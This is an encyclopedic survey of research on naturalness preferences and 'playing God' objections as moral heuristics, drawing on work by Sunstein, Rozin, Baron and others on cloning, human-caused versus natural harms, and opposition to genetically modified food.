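# Naturalness and playing God in moral judgments of new technologies

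## What the naturalness and playing-God heuristics are

People often judge a harm, a product or a technology partly by whether it came from nature or from human beings. Suppose that two oil spills kill the same number of birds, but people caused one and nature caused the other. When Siegrist and Sütterlin (2014) compared judgments of such cases in *Human and Nature‐Caused Hazards*, participants rated the outcome as worse if people had caused it.

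Many shoppers favour natural products over artificial ones, and critics of cloning, genetic modification and assisted conception have called these technologies unnatural or accused their makers of "playing God". A naturalness preference is the tendency to favour what one sees as natural over what one sees as artificial, even when the outcomes are equal. Aversion to playing God is disapproval of people who act in matters that seem beyond their proper sphere. In one influential explanation, both are moral heuristics.

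### From heuristics to moral heuristics

A heuristic is a mental shortcut that usually works but sometimes misleads. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made the idea famous with questions of fact. They asked people how many words in four pages of a novel end in "ing", and how many have "n" as their second-to-last letter. Most people give a higher number for the "ing" words, which cannot be right, since every word ending in "ing" also has "n" there. People go by how easily examples come to mind, and "ing" words come easily. Psychologists call this the availability heuristic, and much of the time it gives a fair estimate.

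Kahneman and a later co-author, Shane Frederick, described the mechanism as substitution, in which a person who faces a hard question about one feature answers an easier question about another. The second feature serves as a proxy, meaning it matters only because it indicates something else.

In 2005 the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein extended this account to ethics. A moral heuristic is a shortcut for deciding what is right or wrong. Someone unsure what morality requires may ask what a trusted judge or religious leader thinks, or whether the new case resembles a familiar one. Everyday rules against lying and breaking promises work similarly. They are good rules, but the rule against lying gives the wrong answer when a lie would save a life. In *Moral Heuristics and Risk*, Sunstein (2010) again argued that people go wrong when they treat a generalization as a universal principle and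 apply it beyond the cases that justified it.

One of Sunstein's examples is emissions trading, in which a government gives companies licences to pollute up to a certain amount and lets them sell the licences to each other. The political theorist Michael Sandel objected that such schemes remove the stigma from polluting. Sunstein traced this objection to a rule that nobody should be able to do wrong for a fee. The rule is sound for assault and theft, where the right amount is zero, but some pollution comes with cars and power stations that people have good reason to want. The rule isn't justified for that pollution, yet people still feel that allowing it for a fee is wrong.

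Sunstein conceded that mistakes of this kind are much harder to prove than mistakes about words in a novel, because people don't agree on the right answers in ethics. He therefore asked readers to accept only "weak consequentialism", the view that the social effects of a law count, other things being equal, in deciding what the law should be. Someone can hold this view without being a utilitarian, and can count rights violations among the bad effects.

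The law professor Matthew Adler, whose commentary appeared with the proposal, thought the premise was too weak to support the conclusion. A person may agree that effects matter and still rank them below a duty to leave nature alone. Sunstein's examples show a mistake only if effects sometimes outweigh such duties. Sunstein allowed that Adler might be right, but he suspected that most people, on reflection, would agree that their intuitions were wrong by their own standards.

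### "Do not play God" and "do not tamper with nature"

Sunstein found moral heuristics in judgments about risk, punishment, and the difference between doing harm and letting it happen. He also found them in debates about reproduction, sex, and nature, where his main example was human cloning.

The ethicist Leon Kass argued in the 1990s that revulsion at cloning contains a kind of wisdom. He listed what repels people: crowds of look-alikes, a woman giving birth to a genetic copy of herself, parents conceiving an exact replacement for a dead child, and "man playing God". Kass held that people perceive through this revulsion, directly and without argument, that cloning violates something they are right to value.

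Sunstein saw the same list as examples of mental shortcuts. Pictures of mass-produced humans come readily to mind, and comparisons with Frankenstein rely on resemblance. He thought the language about playing God came closest to the real psychology. He proposed that people apply a general rule, "do not play God", and that what falls under it differs between societies and changes a good deal over time.

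The rule has a secular form, "do not tamper with nature". Sunstein thought it lay behind much public resistance to genetically modified food. For cloning, he suggested a narrower rule against tampering with the natural processes of human reproduction. Views of what counts as tampering can change greatly, as they did for in vitro fertilization. Gregory Kaebnick recalls in The Hastings Center's *Nature, Human Nature, and Biotechnology* that some people first objected that replacing sexual intercourse with the technique might damage how humans value one another. That objection has largely disappeared.

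Sunstein's argument does not commit him to approving of cloning, and he said he was agnostic. He distinguished cloning to produce a child from cloning to produce cells for treatment. He also named worries that people could examine one by one, such as whether parents would use a cloned child for their own ends, and whether the child would suffer psychologically or have severe physical problems. A person who relies on the heuristic reaches a verdict without answering these questions. People dispute whether that verdict is still a good one, and Sunstein accepted that people might do worse without such rules.

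### Fast intuitions or adopted rules

Sunstein linked moral heuristics to System I, psychologists' term for fast, automatic thinking, as opposed to the slow, reflective thinking of System II. Several commentators doubted that his examples belonged in System I. The psychologist Ilana Ritov distinguished heuristics, which work automatically and through feeling, from moral rules that people follow consciously and on reflection. On that view, someone who has thought hard about cloning and concluded that humans should not redesign reproduction is following a moral rule, not a heuristic.

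Ulrike Hahn, John-Mark Frost and Greg Maio, psychologists at Cardiff University, made a related objection. They argued that "heuristic" should refer to a mental process, and that most of Sunstein's examples are simply rules with a certain content. Identifying a mental process requires evidence of how people reach their judgments, and they thought Sunstein had supplied none. They also thought that finding cases where a rule gives a bad result did not help his argument, since every legal rule eventually does so.

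Sunstein replied that feeling is not essential to a heuristic, because people can use the availability heuristic without feeling anything. He also argued that many apparent principles work like rules of thumb once someone challenges them. He could cite experiments by Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner on "protected values", which are values people say they would never trade away. People held these values less absolutely when the experimenters drew attention to what would be lost by holding them.

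Philip Tetlock, another commentator, had seen something similar in small pilot studies on biotechnology. Most participants at first agreed with Kass's arguments. Tetlock then asked them to imagine that China was modifying the genome of its population, raising its average IQ to 165 and sweeping the Nobel prizes. Opposition fell significantly, and most of those who still objected insisted that the scenario was impossible.

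These findings support only part of the reply, that many people hold the rule less firmly than they first say. They do not show that people reached the rule quickly or without thought, since people can also set aside a carefully considered principle when following it would have bad enough consequences. Tetlock himself believed that heuristics were only part of the explanation, because people also refuse certain trade-offs to declare what kind of community they belong to.

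The philosopher Paul Weirich questioned whether people hold a rule against tampering with nature. He noted that they don't mind tampering with it to stop tooth decay, and suggested that they may believe only that tampering is risky, or may distrust safety assessments paid for by industry. Sunstein replied that Weirich had no evidence about how ordinary people reason, and that Weirich's alternative explanations were heuristics too.

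The legal scholar Barbara Fried proposed a test for whether an intuition is a principle or a heuristic, regardless of how quickly it comes to mind. It is a principle if a person, after scrutinizing it hard alongside everything else they believe, still holds it as an end in itself and not as an uncertain means to something else. By that test, "do not tamper with nature" may express a heuristic in one person and a principle in another, and a survey that records only whether people agree with the statement cannot show which it is.

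### What people mean by "natural"

Michael Gorman, who studies how people reason about technology, observed in the same exchange that the rule against tampering depends on a person's idea of nature, which varies between cultures. Even within one culture, the word "nature" has several meanings, four of which matter most in arguments about technology.

In the first sense, natural means free of human intervention. Birnbacher's encyclopedia entry *Naturalness* defines the natural as what would exist, and exist in the way it does, without humans. Taken strictly, this definition is of little use for comparing technologies. A United States presidential commission pointed out in 1982 that if "nature" means whatever obeys the laws of nature, then everything people do is natural, and if it means whatever people have left alone, then nothing they do is. Siipi's *Dimensions of Naturalness* (2008) notes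 that products of organic farming and genetically modified organisms are equally unnatural if the standard is total independence from humans. Telling them apart requires treating naturalness as a matter of degree, as Birnbacher does by placing the natural and the artificial at two ends of a spectrum. Kaebnick also defends treating naturalness this way, arguing that a national park is natural compared with a factory and that the hard cases in between are no worse than those that trouble other moral ideas, such as informed consent.

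A thing may also count as natural because it, or something just like it, occurs in the environment. Defenders of new technologies tend to prefer this sense. For example, genes sometimes pass between species without human involvement, so a defender of genetic engineering can say that scientists are copying what already happens.

In a third sense, "natural" means familiar. People tend to call whatever they are used to natural, and "unnatural" then means little more than odd. Siipi notes that familiarity is a relation between a thing and a person. The same food can therefore be natural to one person and unnatural to another, and an unchanged technology can become natural in this sense as people get used to it.

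Finally, "natural" can mean in keeping with a proper order. *On the nature of naturalness* (Nawaz and Satterfield, 2022), a review of how philosophers and social scientists use the concept, applies this sense to whatever leaves humans in their correct place in the world. Nawaz and Satterfield include "playing God" under this sense and add that the order may or may not involve God. The two heuristics meet here, because accusing a scientist of playing God means saying that a human has overstepped their place, whatever the resulting organism is like.

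A cloned animal is highly unnatural in its history, because its origin involves a great deal of human interference. Ideally, though, it is natural in its properties, which are no different from those of an animal that came into being without interference. One person can therefore call a cloned sheep unnatural and another can call it natural without contradicting each other. Siipi contrasts the clone with a cow that scientists have engineered to produce medicine in its milk, which is unnatural in its history, odd in its properties and unfamiliar to most people. She warns that showing that one form of unnaturalness matters morally does not show that the others do. Showing that a clone is perfectly healthy would address an objection to its properties but not an objection to its origin.

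The ambiguity also affects the research. Psychologists measure perceived naturalness, which is how natural people rate something to be, whatever its actual origin. According to Nawaz and Satterfield, survey researchers commonly leave "natural" undefined and assume that participants all mean the same thing by it. Yet a 2020 study by Swiney, which they cite, found that some people consider a wholly synthetic gene more natural than a combination of existing genes from distantly related species. Someone who cared only about human intervention would probably say the opposite, so these participants may have been thinking about the boundaries between species.

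The Nuffield Council on Bioethics report *Ideas about naturalness in public and political debates* (2015) examined the use of "natural" and "unnatural" in British media articles, parliamentary debates and the reports of civil society and science organisations. Writers and speakers mostly used "natural" neutrally, but often used "unnatural" to mean that something was bad. Organisations representing scientists almost never used either word to express approval or disapproval. The Council concluded that the words are often placeholders for other concerns, including the risks of new science, disgust, and religious belief. People who give a technology a low naturalness score may therefore be expressing one of these concerns, which may have little to do with nature.

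### Three claims to keep apart

Whether people judge in these ways, whether they are mistaken to do so, and whether a machine would learn to do the same are separate questions. Experiments can establish how people judge, but calling the judgment a mistake requires a further premise about what ought to matter. In the case of the oil spill, the premise might be that only the number of dead birds counts. Someone who thinks that human responsibility makes an outcome worse will reject that premise.

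The claim about machines concerns learned value models, which are AI systems, or parts of AI systems, that developers train on human judgments to predict or apply what people approve of. For example, a model given a description of a new fertility treatment might score how acceptable people would find it.

Such a model could learn a preference for naturalness whether or not that preference is an error, because its training rewards agreement with people. It might not learn one if the judgments in its training data rarely depended on whether something was natural, or if the people who supplied them meant different things by "natural". There is little direct evidence about which happens.

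## Why the same harm seems worse when people cause it

People favour natural foods and medicines over artificial ones, but perhaps only because natural products bring pleasant things to mind. *Would you rather be injured by lightning or a downed power line* (Rudski, Osei and colleagues, 2011) therefore tested whether people also prefer natural causes of harm, such as lightning and poison ivy, which lack these pleasant associations.

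The 185 participants, most of them American undergraduates, compared ten pairs of harms in an online survey. In each pair, one harm had a mainly natural cause and the other a mainly artificial one, and the instructions described the two as equally severe. Participants said which seemed scarier, more dangerous, more likely, more unfair and worse, and which they would prefer if one of the two had to happen. They answered on a five-point scale from the natural version to the artificial one, with "neutral" in the middle.

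| Harm | Natural cause | Artificial cause | Preferred natural | No preference | Preferred artificial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken leg | hiking | car accident | 125 | 30 | 30 |
| Food poisoning | organic restaurant | fast food | 79 | 69 | 37 |
| Electrical burns | lightning | downed power line | 86 | 71 | 28 |
| Lung cancer | genetic influence | smoking | 81 | 60 | 44 |
| Severe sunburn | day at the beach | tanning bed | 136 | 36 | 13 |
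| Severe rash | poison ivy | formaldehyde | 131 | 42 | 9 |
| Puncture wound | dog bite | stabbing | 114 | 42 | 26 |
| Evacuation of a town | volcano | power plant accident | 115 | 58 | 9 |
| Deaths of 30 elderly people | heat wave | carbon monoxide | 79 | 71 | 31 |
| Temporary paralysis | dart frog | nerve gas | 71 | 87 | 21 |

In every pair, significantly more people preferred the natural cause than preferred the artificial one. For a broken leg, 125 preferred the hiking accident and 30 the car accident. But in half of the pairs, fewer than half of the participants chose the natural cause, and for paralysis the most common answer was no preference.

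Rudski and colleagues also tested each participant's ten answers separately, to see whether some people preferred artificial causes despite the overall result. Ninety-seven people showed a statistically significant preference for natural causes, compared with about nine expected by chance, and nobody showed a significant preference for artificial ones. The other 88 showed no preference consistent enough to detect from ten answers.

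Participants also tended to rate the artificial version as more dangerous (in nine pairs), scarier (in eight) and worse (in seven), so they might have been avoiding whatever seemed more threatening, whether or not it was natural. To examine this, the researchers estimated the preference of someone who rated the two versions equally scary, dangerous and bad. That person would still lean towards the natural cause, by 0.27 on a scale where zero means no preference. If the ratings captured people's fears imperfectly, though, fear could still explain some of the remaining preference.

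The answers about lightning and lung cancer are harder to explain by fear. More people found the lightning scarier than the power line (127 to 27), yet more preferred the lightning (86 to 28). More people also found inherited lung cancer scarier than a smoker's lung cancer (122 to 17) and worse (83 to 28), but more still preferred the inherited cancer (81 to 44).

### What else differs between the pairs

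Someone who prefers a dog bite to a stabbing may be thinking about the attacker's intentions and not about nature, since only the stabbing is usually a crime. Of the two lung cancers, people may prefer the one they did not bring on themselves, since smokers know the risk. Hiking and a day at the beach are pleasant until something goes wrong, so the survey did not entirely remove the pleasant associations that complicate research on food. People may also fear formaldehyde, an industrial chemical, for reasons unrelated to rashes.

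Some participants may not have accepted that the harms were equal. Car accidents often kill people and hiking accidents rarely do, so a broken leg from a car accident may suggest a worse accident than the one described. Rudski and colleagues raised this objection but doubted that it could explain every result, since people preferred the lightning even though they found it scarier.

They also thought that starting with the broken leg had made the idea of equal severity clear. But every participant saw the pairs in the same order, so a habit of choosing the natural option, formed on the first pair, could have carried over to the other nine.

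A second group of 91 people then rated the same pairs for responsibility and outrage. In nine of the ten pairs, more people thought the artificial version reflected a perpetrator's choice or responsibility. In seven, more people felt greater outrage at the artificial version. For example, 59 people were more outraged by the stabbing and 8 by the dog bite. Even in the lightning pair, 69 people held the victim more responsible for stepping on a power line and only 6 for the lightning burn. For lung cancer, 86 people held the smoker more responsible and one chose the person with the inherited disease.

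The researchers compared the averages for the ten pairs to see whether these differences explained the original preferences. Preference for the natural cause correlated at 0.42 with the victim's responsibility, 0.17 with the perpetrator's and 0.42 with outrage. None of these correlations was statistically significant, and a preference for natural causes remained after they controlled for all three factors.

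Ten pairs are too few to settle the matter, however. Different people rated responsibility and stated preferences, so each pair provided only one data point. With ten points, a correlation must reach about 0.63 to be significant, so a fairly strong influence of blame could go unnoticed. The remaining preference is also hard to interpret. To measure the effect of nature alone, researchers would need pairs in which blame was equal on both sides, and this set contained hardly any.

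### How feelings could produce the difference

The best-known explanation is the affect heuristic, which means judging a thing's risks and benefits by how good or bad it feels. On this account, a person who hears about a hazard has a good or bad feeling about it before considering any probabilities. A good feeling leads them to conclude that it is safe and useful, and a bad one that it is dangerous and has little to offer. This is the kind of substitution that Kahneman and Frederick described, because the person answers "How do I feel about it?" instead of "How dangerous is it?"

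Many people in Western countries associate nature with good things, so they tend to judge natural hazards more leniently. Rudski and colleagues cite a 1992 survey in which 45 percent of respondents thought that natural chemicals were generally less harmful than man-made ones. They suggest that the same association helps explain why people who know that the sun can cause skin cancer still ignore the danger.

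Siegrist and Sütterlin tested the explanation in four experiments. Their oil spill scenario is a better comparison than a dog bite and a stabbing because only the cause of the harm changes. They also gave identical risk information about nuclear and solar power to participants, who still evaluated nuclear power more negatively. People's existing feelings about each energy source influenced how they interpreted the new information.

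Siegrist and Sütterlin then tested whether feelings explained the harsher ratings of human-caused outcomes. They reported full mediation, meaning that once they adjusted for how participants felt in the situation, the cause of the harm made no detectable further difference to the ratings. Two people who felt equally bad about a spill would be predicted to rate it similarly, even if one had read that it had a human cause and the other that it had a natural one.

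Full mediation fits the affect heuristic, but it does not prove that the feeling came first. The statistics might look the same if participants decided that an oil company had behaved badly, became angry as a result, and then reported both the anger and a low rating. Psychologists disagree about the order. *On the relationship between personal experience, affect and risk perception* (van der Linden, 2014) compared three theories in the case of climate change risks, only one of which treats feeling simply as a fast heuristic that guides judgment.

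The energy comparison is also weaker evidence about nature than the oil spill is, because a solar panel is as much a human product as a reactor, although it runs on sunlight. The comparison does show that people can judge two technologies differently even when the stated risks are the same. That isn't necessarily irrational, since a participant may know of past nuclear accidents and doubt that a short description has covered everything that could go wrong.

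How well the theory fits the results also depends on which feeling it refers to. If the feeling is fear, the lightning result is a problem, because people preferred the option that frightened them more. Outrage fits the lightning pair better, since 55 of the 91 people in the second group felt more outrage about the power line and 16 about the lightning. But outrage does not fit the lung cancer pair, where 53 felt more outrage about the inherited disease and 26 about the smoker's. If any negative feeling counts, the theory can accommodate all these results, but it predicts very little in advance.

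### How large and how reliable the effect is

Research on the subject began with a dispute over money. Economists valuing a remote lake or an obscure species sometimes ask people what they would pay to protect it, a method called contingent valuation. Lawyers had become interested in these estimates because the estimates could determine how much a polluter owed. In standard economic reasoning, the value of saving a seabird should not depend on what threatens it.

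In *Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, Kahneman, Ritov and colleagues (1993) tested this with threats to health and the environment that they attributed to either human or natural causes. For example, people offered more to save seabirds from oil spills than from a new epidemic disease. The researchers named this the outrage effect. Across the issues, the difference was statistically significant but not large. Chevron, an oil company, funded the research through a grant that the University of California administered.

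Participants in that experiment saw both kinds of cause, which may have drawn their attention to the contrast. In *Determinants of Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, Kahneman and Ritov (1994) repeated part of it with separate groups, so nobody saw two versions of the same problem. Visitors to a science museum in San Francisco read short headlines and wrote down how much they would donate to deal with each problem. The researchers counted any answer above $100 as $100.

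People offered an average of $6.35 for threatened dolphins when the cause was natural and $18.85 when it was human. The averages were $11.40 and $12.97 for skin cancer, and $8.35 and $8.49 for endangered Australian mammals. Overall, the cause accounted for 1.3 percent of the variation in the amounts offered. When Kahneman and Ritov asked other visitors whether they would support government action on the same problems, the cause made no significant difference.

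So the effect remained, but most of it came from the dolphins, and it appeared to be smaller than in the earlier experiment. This also matters for the ten pairs of harms, because Rudski and colleagues presented the natural and artificial versions side by side, which probably makes the cause seem more important than it would to someone reading about a single accident.

Later results are mixed. *The effect of varying the causes of environmental problems on stated WTP* (willingness to pay) reports a field experiment in the Netherlands. The experiment confirmed that people would pay significantly more to correct problems caused by humans than problems caused by nature. But the researchers found no support for the idea that moral responsibility for the problem mattered.

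The psychologist Jonathan Baron found nearly the opposite. In an experiment in his *Thinking About Global Warming* (2006), 76 people imagined living in a rich country and decided how much rich countries should sacrifice now to limit the economic damage from warming in fifty years. The cause of the warming varied among nature, poor countries, rich countries including the participant's own, and rich countries excluding it.

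Participants were at least as willing to pay when the warming was natural as when rich countries in general had caused it, but less willing when poor countries had. Other things being equal, they would pay most when their own country was among those that had caused it. Baron concluded that responsibility mattered but naturalness as such did not. He suggested that earlier findings might also reflect people's sense of responsibility for what their own group has done.

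The two experiments asked different questions, so their results do not directly contradict each other. Baron's participants decided what countries owe, where responsibility clearly matters, while the Dutch participants decided what they would pay to correct an environmental problem. Baron's sample was also small. Still, his result is a reason not to treat the preference for natural harms as universal, and it shows that researchers can easily mistake an effect of responsibility for one of naturalness when an experiment does not separate the two.

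### Blame, deterrence and repetition

People can blame an oil company, punish it and make it more careful, but they can't do any of this to a volcano. A harsher reaction to human-caused harm may therefore be reasonable even when the immediate damage is the same.

An essay on the website Reducing Suffering, *Intention-based moral reactions distort intuitions about wild animals*, makes part of this case. The prospect of punishment gives potential offenders a reason to hold back. Punishment is less effective against people who act in a passion or while insane, which helps explain why the law treats them more leniently. Prison also keeps dangerous people away from others, and someone who kills fifty people through bad luck is less of a future danger than someone who kills one person on purpose.

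Similarly, the oil spill from a badly run platform suggests that the company may run other platforms just as badly. A reader who rates that spill as worse than a natural one may be counting birds that future spills might kill. Unless the experimenters rule out further spills, equal numbers of dead birds do not guarantee equal harm overall.

Baron accepts that outcomes people cause are generally easier to control, but he replies that if control is what matters, people should ask about it directly. He observes that many people think there would be less reason to cut emissions if humans had not caused global warming, even if the warming were dangerous and cutting emissions would prevent it. In that case, the benefit of acting is the same whatever the cause, so controllability cannot justify the difference in judgment.

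In 1993, Baron and Ritov asked how much compensation an injured person should receive, for instance someone who had become infertile. Participants favoured more compensation when a drug had caused the injury than when a natural disease had, even when the amount had no effect on the penalty that the drug's maker paid, so deterrence cannot explain the difference. A defender of the higher award could answer that the victim of a careless company has been wronged as well as injured, and deserves something for both.

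Deaths are harder to compare because their causes differ in many ways. In a nationally representative American survey by the economist W. Kip Viscusi, people valued preventing a death from terrorism about as highly as preventing a traffic death, and almost twice as highly as preventing a death from a natural disaster. Intention alone cannot explain the gap, since few drivers mean to kill anyone. Vanderbilt Law School's *Study by W. Kip Viscusi looks at values assigned to fatalities* mentions two other influences, dread of terrorism and the belief that people who live in disaster zones have partly chosen their risk. Traffic also poses a greater personal risk to most respondents than terrorism.

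Part of the difficulty is that people asked how bad a harm was may be judging the damage, the conduct that led to it, or what should happen next. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade argued in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions* (1999) that sums of money often express a general attitude, so a large offer to save dolphins from pollution may convey anger at polluters rather than a higher value for dolphins.

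In experiments on lawsuits over dangerous products, participants judged how outrageous a company's behaviour was separately from how much to punish it. They rated the behaviour as equally outrageous whether the resulting injury was mild or severe, but they wanted to punish the company more when the injury was severe.

Blame seems to distort people's estimates of damage, an effect studied by the psychologists Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske. Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment* describes an experiment in which 80 people read about a chief executive who had made a bad investment, either by accident or on purpose. In another test, participants saw a series of figures for damage and had only to add them up. The Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm* reports that people who believed the harm was intentional overestimated the total, even when they could enter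 punitive damages separately and when the researchers paid them for accuracy.

A sum has a correct answer, so this is a mistake by any moral standard. But it concerns deliberate harm, and an oil spill is usually an accident. In *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms*, Ames and Fiske then developed more direct measures of the desire to blame, which earlier researchers had mostly inferred from other judgments. Such measures could also help researchers study reactions to the oil spill, if they recorded each participant's wish to blame someone alongside a separate estimate of the damage.

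## Preference for the natural in food, medicine and climate technology

Health does not fully explain why some Americans prefer natural food, although they often give it as their reason. The psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues tested this explanation with undergraduates and a representative sample of American adults. When the researchers specified that a natural and an artificial food were equally healthy, or that two such medicines were equally effective, the great majority of people who preferred the natural version still preferred it. A majority still did when the researchers specified that the two versions were chemically identical.

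These are majorities only of the participants who favoured natural products. That preference was stronger for food than for medicine.

Scott and Rozin describe a similar result for vitamins in *Actually, natural is neutral*. People who read that a natural and a synthetic vitamin were chemically identical still thought the natural one was safer. Identical substances cannot differ in safety, so these people either made a mistake or did not accept the description. Scott and Rozin allow that some people may not believe the two vitamins can ever be truly identical. They might suspect that the factory had left traces of something in the pill, which would be an ordinary worry about health.

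### Why a product's history matters

If people accept that two products are identical, the only difference is how each came to exist. In *The Meaning of “Natural”* (2005), Rozin asked college students and members of the Philadelphia jury pool to rate the naturalness of various things before and after changes such as freezing, adding an ingredient, domestication and genetic engineering.

Inserting a gene from another species lowered naturalness ratings most. Domestication lowered them much less, although breeding has altered the bodies and genes of domestic animals far more than a single inserted gene would. Participants considered a cocker spaniel only modestly less natural than a wolf. Ratings also differed very little between inserting a gene from the same species and inserting one from a completely different form of life, such as a plant gene in an animal. Rozin concluded that how a thing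 has been processed affects its perceived naturalness more than what it contains does.

A spaniel and a genetically modified plant differ in both history and contents. To separate history from contents, Rozin described tomato paste that had a little sugar added and then removed. The paste had the same contents as before but a longer history of processing.

He put such cases to 196 people waiting for trains in Philadelphia. About half rated tomato paste and half rated spring water. They scored naturalness from 0, for something like a plastic toy car, to 100, for something like a tree on a mountain peak that no human had ever visited. After a change was made and then reversed, the average score was about 20 points lower for tomato paste and about 30 points lower for water.

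Reversing the change appeared to make the product seem even less natural. Participants rated the paste about 7 points less natural when the added sugar had been removed than when it was still there. The restored product scored lower than the altered one in all four versions of the test, though in one of the water versions the difference was only 2 points and could easily have been due to chance.

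Participants also rated how acceptable each product was, and here the effects were smaller. The restored products scored 6 to 16 points below the originals but only about 3 points below the altered products, and none of the differences from the altered products was statistically significant. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that undoing a change does not restore what people liked about the original, but only weak evidence that people find the restored product less acceptable than the altered one.

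Rozin's proposed explanation is contagion, the sense that contact passes on something lasting. For example, a person may refuse to drink from a sterilized glass because it once held a cockroach. Similarly, brief contact with something unnatural may seem to spoil a food permanently, even if no trace is detectable. Contagion would also explain why mixing water from two natural sources hardly lowers how natural it seems, since neither source can contaminate the other.

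The added sugar cannot be the only contaminant, though. In one version of the test, the researchers described removing some of the paste's own sugar and putting it back. Nothing foreign was added, but the paste's naturalness rating fell by about as much as when it was. Contagion can explain this only if it includes contact with people and their machinery, a possibility that Rozin accepts. A simpler explanation is that people see each processing step as a further departure from nature. Both explanations predict the ratings Rozin obtained.

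### Reasons about effects and reasons about what is proper

Rozin and his colleagues distinguish two kinds of reason for preferring natural things. Instrumental reasons concern effects, such as better health, better taste or less damage to the environment. A person with an ideational reason thinks natural things are morally or aesthetically better in themselves, whatever their effects.

When Rozin and his colleagues challenged people's claims about health and safety, many fell back on saying that natural was "just better". This is consistent with an ideational reason for the preference, but also with a habit that began with beliefs about health and outlasted them, because people cannot always say where their preferences came from.

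Instrumental reasons also matter, as choices about medicine show. Scott (2017) argued in *The Nature Of Natural* that people expect natural remedies to be safer but less potent than synthetic ones. Healthy people care more about safety, while people who are already ill may accept more risk for a stronger treatment. People should therefore want naturalness more in products that prevent illness than in products that cure it.

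In a national American health survey, Scott found that people put more emphasis on naturalness when they were trying to prevent illness than when they were trying to cure it. She also reported this difference for the same product, depending on whether people would use it for prevention or cure. One of her examples is insulin, most of which now comes from genetic engineering. Consumers widely approve of it, although many of them avoid genetically modified food.

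In further research, Scott examined naturalness as a sign that a product can be trusted. People preferred the natural version more strongly when they did not know the brand. A familiar brand gives shoppers another reason to trust a product, so they rely less on its naturalness.

In both cases people use naturalness as a proxy, since they want it most where safety matters most or where they have little other information. Researchers therefore cannot treat every preference for a natural product as a moral view about nature. People may still have ideational reasons as well. Someone who thinks natural things are better in themselves may take a synthetic antibiotic because treating an infection matters more.

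### Opposition to genetically modified food

People's opposition to a technology is easier to recognise as moral if they say they would still oppose it whatever its risks and benefits. Psychologists call this consequence insensitivity, and the best-known evidence for it concerns genetically modified food.

Scientific bodies have concluded that food from genetically modified crops is no riskier to eat than food from conventionally bred ones. In a Pew Research Center survey, 88 percent of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science considered such food safe to eat, compared with 37 percent of the public. Many researchers have tried to explain this gap by beliefs about risk, trust in companies and regulators, or scientific knowledge.

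Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016), in *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, proposed a different explanation. Americans know little about genetic modification and say so, yet many firmly oppose it. Scott and colleagues argued that this makes sense if people are following a moral rule, because they can follow a rule against altering genes without knowing what the alteration does.

In 2013 they surveyed Americans online, using a sample that matched the population in age, gender and income. After they removed people who failed simple checks of attention, 859 remained. Participants agreed or disagreed with four statements about genetically engineering plants and animals:

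- They did not oppose it.
- It "should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks".
- Allowing a small amount would be as wrong as allowing twice as much.
- It would be wrong even in a country where everybody thought otherwise.

The researchers classified people as absolute opponents if they opposed the practice and agreed with the statement about benefits and risks. They excluded 56 people who said that they did not oppose the practice but that it should be prohibited. Of the other 803, 515 (64 percent) were opposed, and 366 of those opponents (71 percent) were absolute. Answers to the last three statements were usually consistent, and classifying people by the other statements gave very similar results.

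Scott and colleagues then asked participants to imagine someone eating genetically modified tomatoes, apples, tuna or milk, and to rate how disgusted and how angry this made them. Participants also completed a standard questionnaire on how easily they feel disgust in general.

| Group | People | Average disgust at someone eating modified food (1 to 9) | Average general sensitivity to disgust |
|---|---|---|---|
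| Supporters | 288 | 2.62 | 1.88 |
| Other opponents | 149 | 4.42 | 2.11 |
| Absolute opponents | 366 | 5.48 | 2.33 |

Absolute opponents were the most disgusted, and they were also more easily disgusted by things unrelated to genes. Anger helped distinguish opponents from supporters, but it did not distinguish absolute opponents from the others once the researchers took disgust into account.

Disgust might be how people react whenever someone breaks a moral rule they hold absolutely. To check, Scott and colleagues asked the same questions about fishing methods that kill dolphins, which 72 percent of participants opposed absolutely. There, anger rather than disgust distinguished absolute opponents from other opponents. The researchers concluded that something about genetically modified food in particular provokes disgust, perhaps its connection with eating, its seeming unnaturalness or the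 idea of contamination.

### Whether absolute answers mean absolute opposition

Gray and Schein (2016) immediately objected to this finding. In *No Absolutism Here*, they argued that people who agree with the statement about benefits and risks may be unable to imagine the situation it describes. They compared it to asking whether child prostitution should be prohibited however great its benefits. Almost everyone would say yes because it harms children, and nobody who says yes is picturing a world without that harm. Similarly, an opponent of modified food who is sure that it causes cancer may agree with the statement while still picturing that harm.

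Gray and Schein also reanalysed the survey data. Among the absolute opponents, those who saw greater risks in modified food wanted tighter legal restrictions on it. Perceived risk explained more than 30 times as much of the variation in their support for restrictions as disgust did. The link between perceived risk and support for restrictions was, if anything, slightly stronger among absolute opponents than among other opponents. Gray and Schein took this to mean that the supposed absolutists care about harm as much as anyone.

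The reanalysis shows that disgust is a poor predictor of how much regulation people want, but it is weaker evidence against absolutism. A person can consider something wrong in principle, also believe it is dangerous, and want stricter laws the more dangerous it seems. The dislike may even cause the belief in danger, as the affect heuristic would predict. Gray and Schein also acknowledge that disgust is the best predictor of which opponents describe their opposition as absolute.

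Scott reports a pilot study of whether arguments for modified food could change opponents' minds. The 355 participants, recruited online, read ten arguments, including the food's potential to prevent blindness caused by a lack of vitamin A. They read them either before or after answering the questions about absolute opposition. Absolute opposition was 29 percent among those who read the arguments first and 35 percent among those who read them afterwards, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

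Absolute opponents found even the best of the arguments unpersuasive, so they may seem indifferent to benefits only because they do not believe in them. To test whether benefits would change their minds, a study would have to get them to accept, for the sake of argument, that the food was safe and useful.

The psychologist Edward Royzman and his colleagues examined whether opponents of genetically modified food are moral absolutists in *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?* (2019). Across five studies, they found that most apparent absolutists did not understand the statement used to identify them, could not give a valid answer to it, or both. When the researchers clarified the question and screened out people who could not validly answer it, absolute opposition fell to nearly zero. When they helped opponents imagine a world in which modified food was safe and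 constructive, most said they would welcome it there.

Tetlock's pilot studies on biotechnology had suggested the same thing. In both cases, many people who seem to oppose a technology whatever its benefits actually doubt that it has any. However, screening out everyone who will not suppose that modified food is safe could remove some real absolutists. Some of these people may have misunderstood the task, but others may be refusing to bargain over a principle.

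Scott and Rozin later conceded that many people who agree with the absolute statements may not mean them literally. They may mean only that consequences do not count for much in this case. Scott and Rozin think this would still be "something like a moral force".

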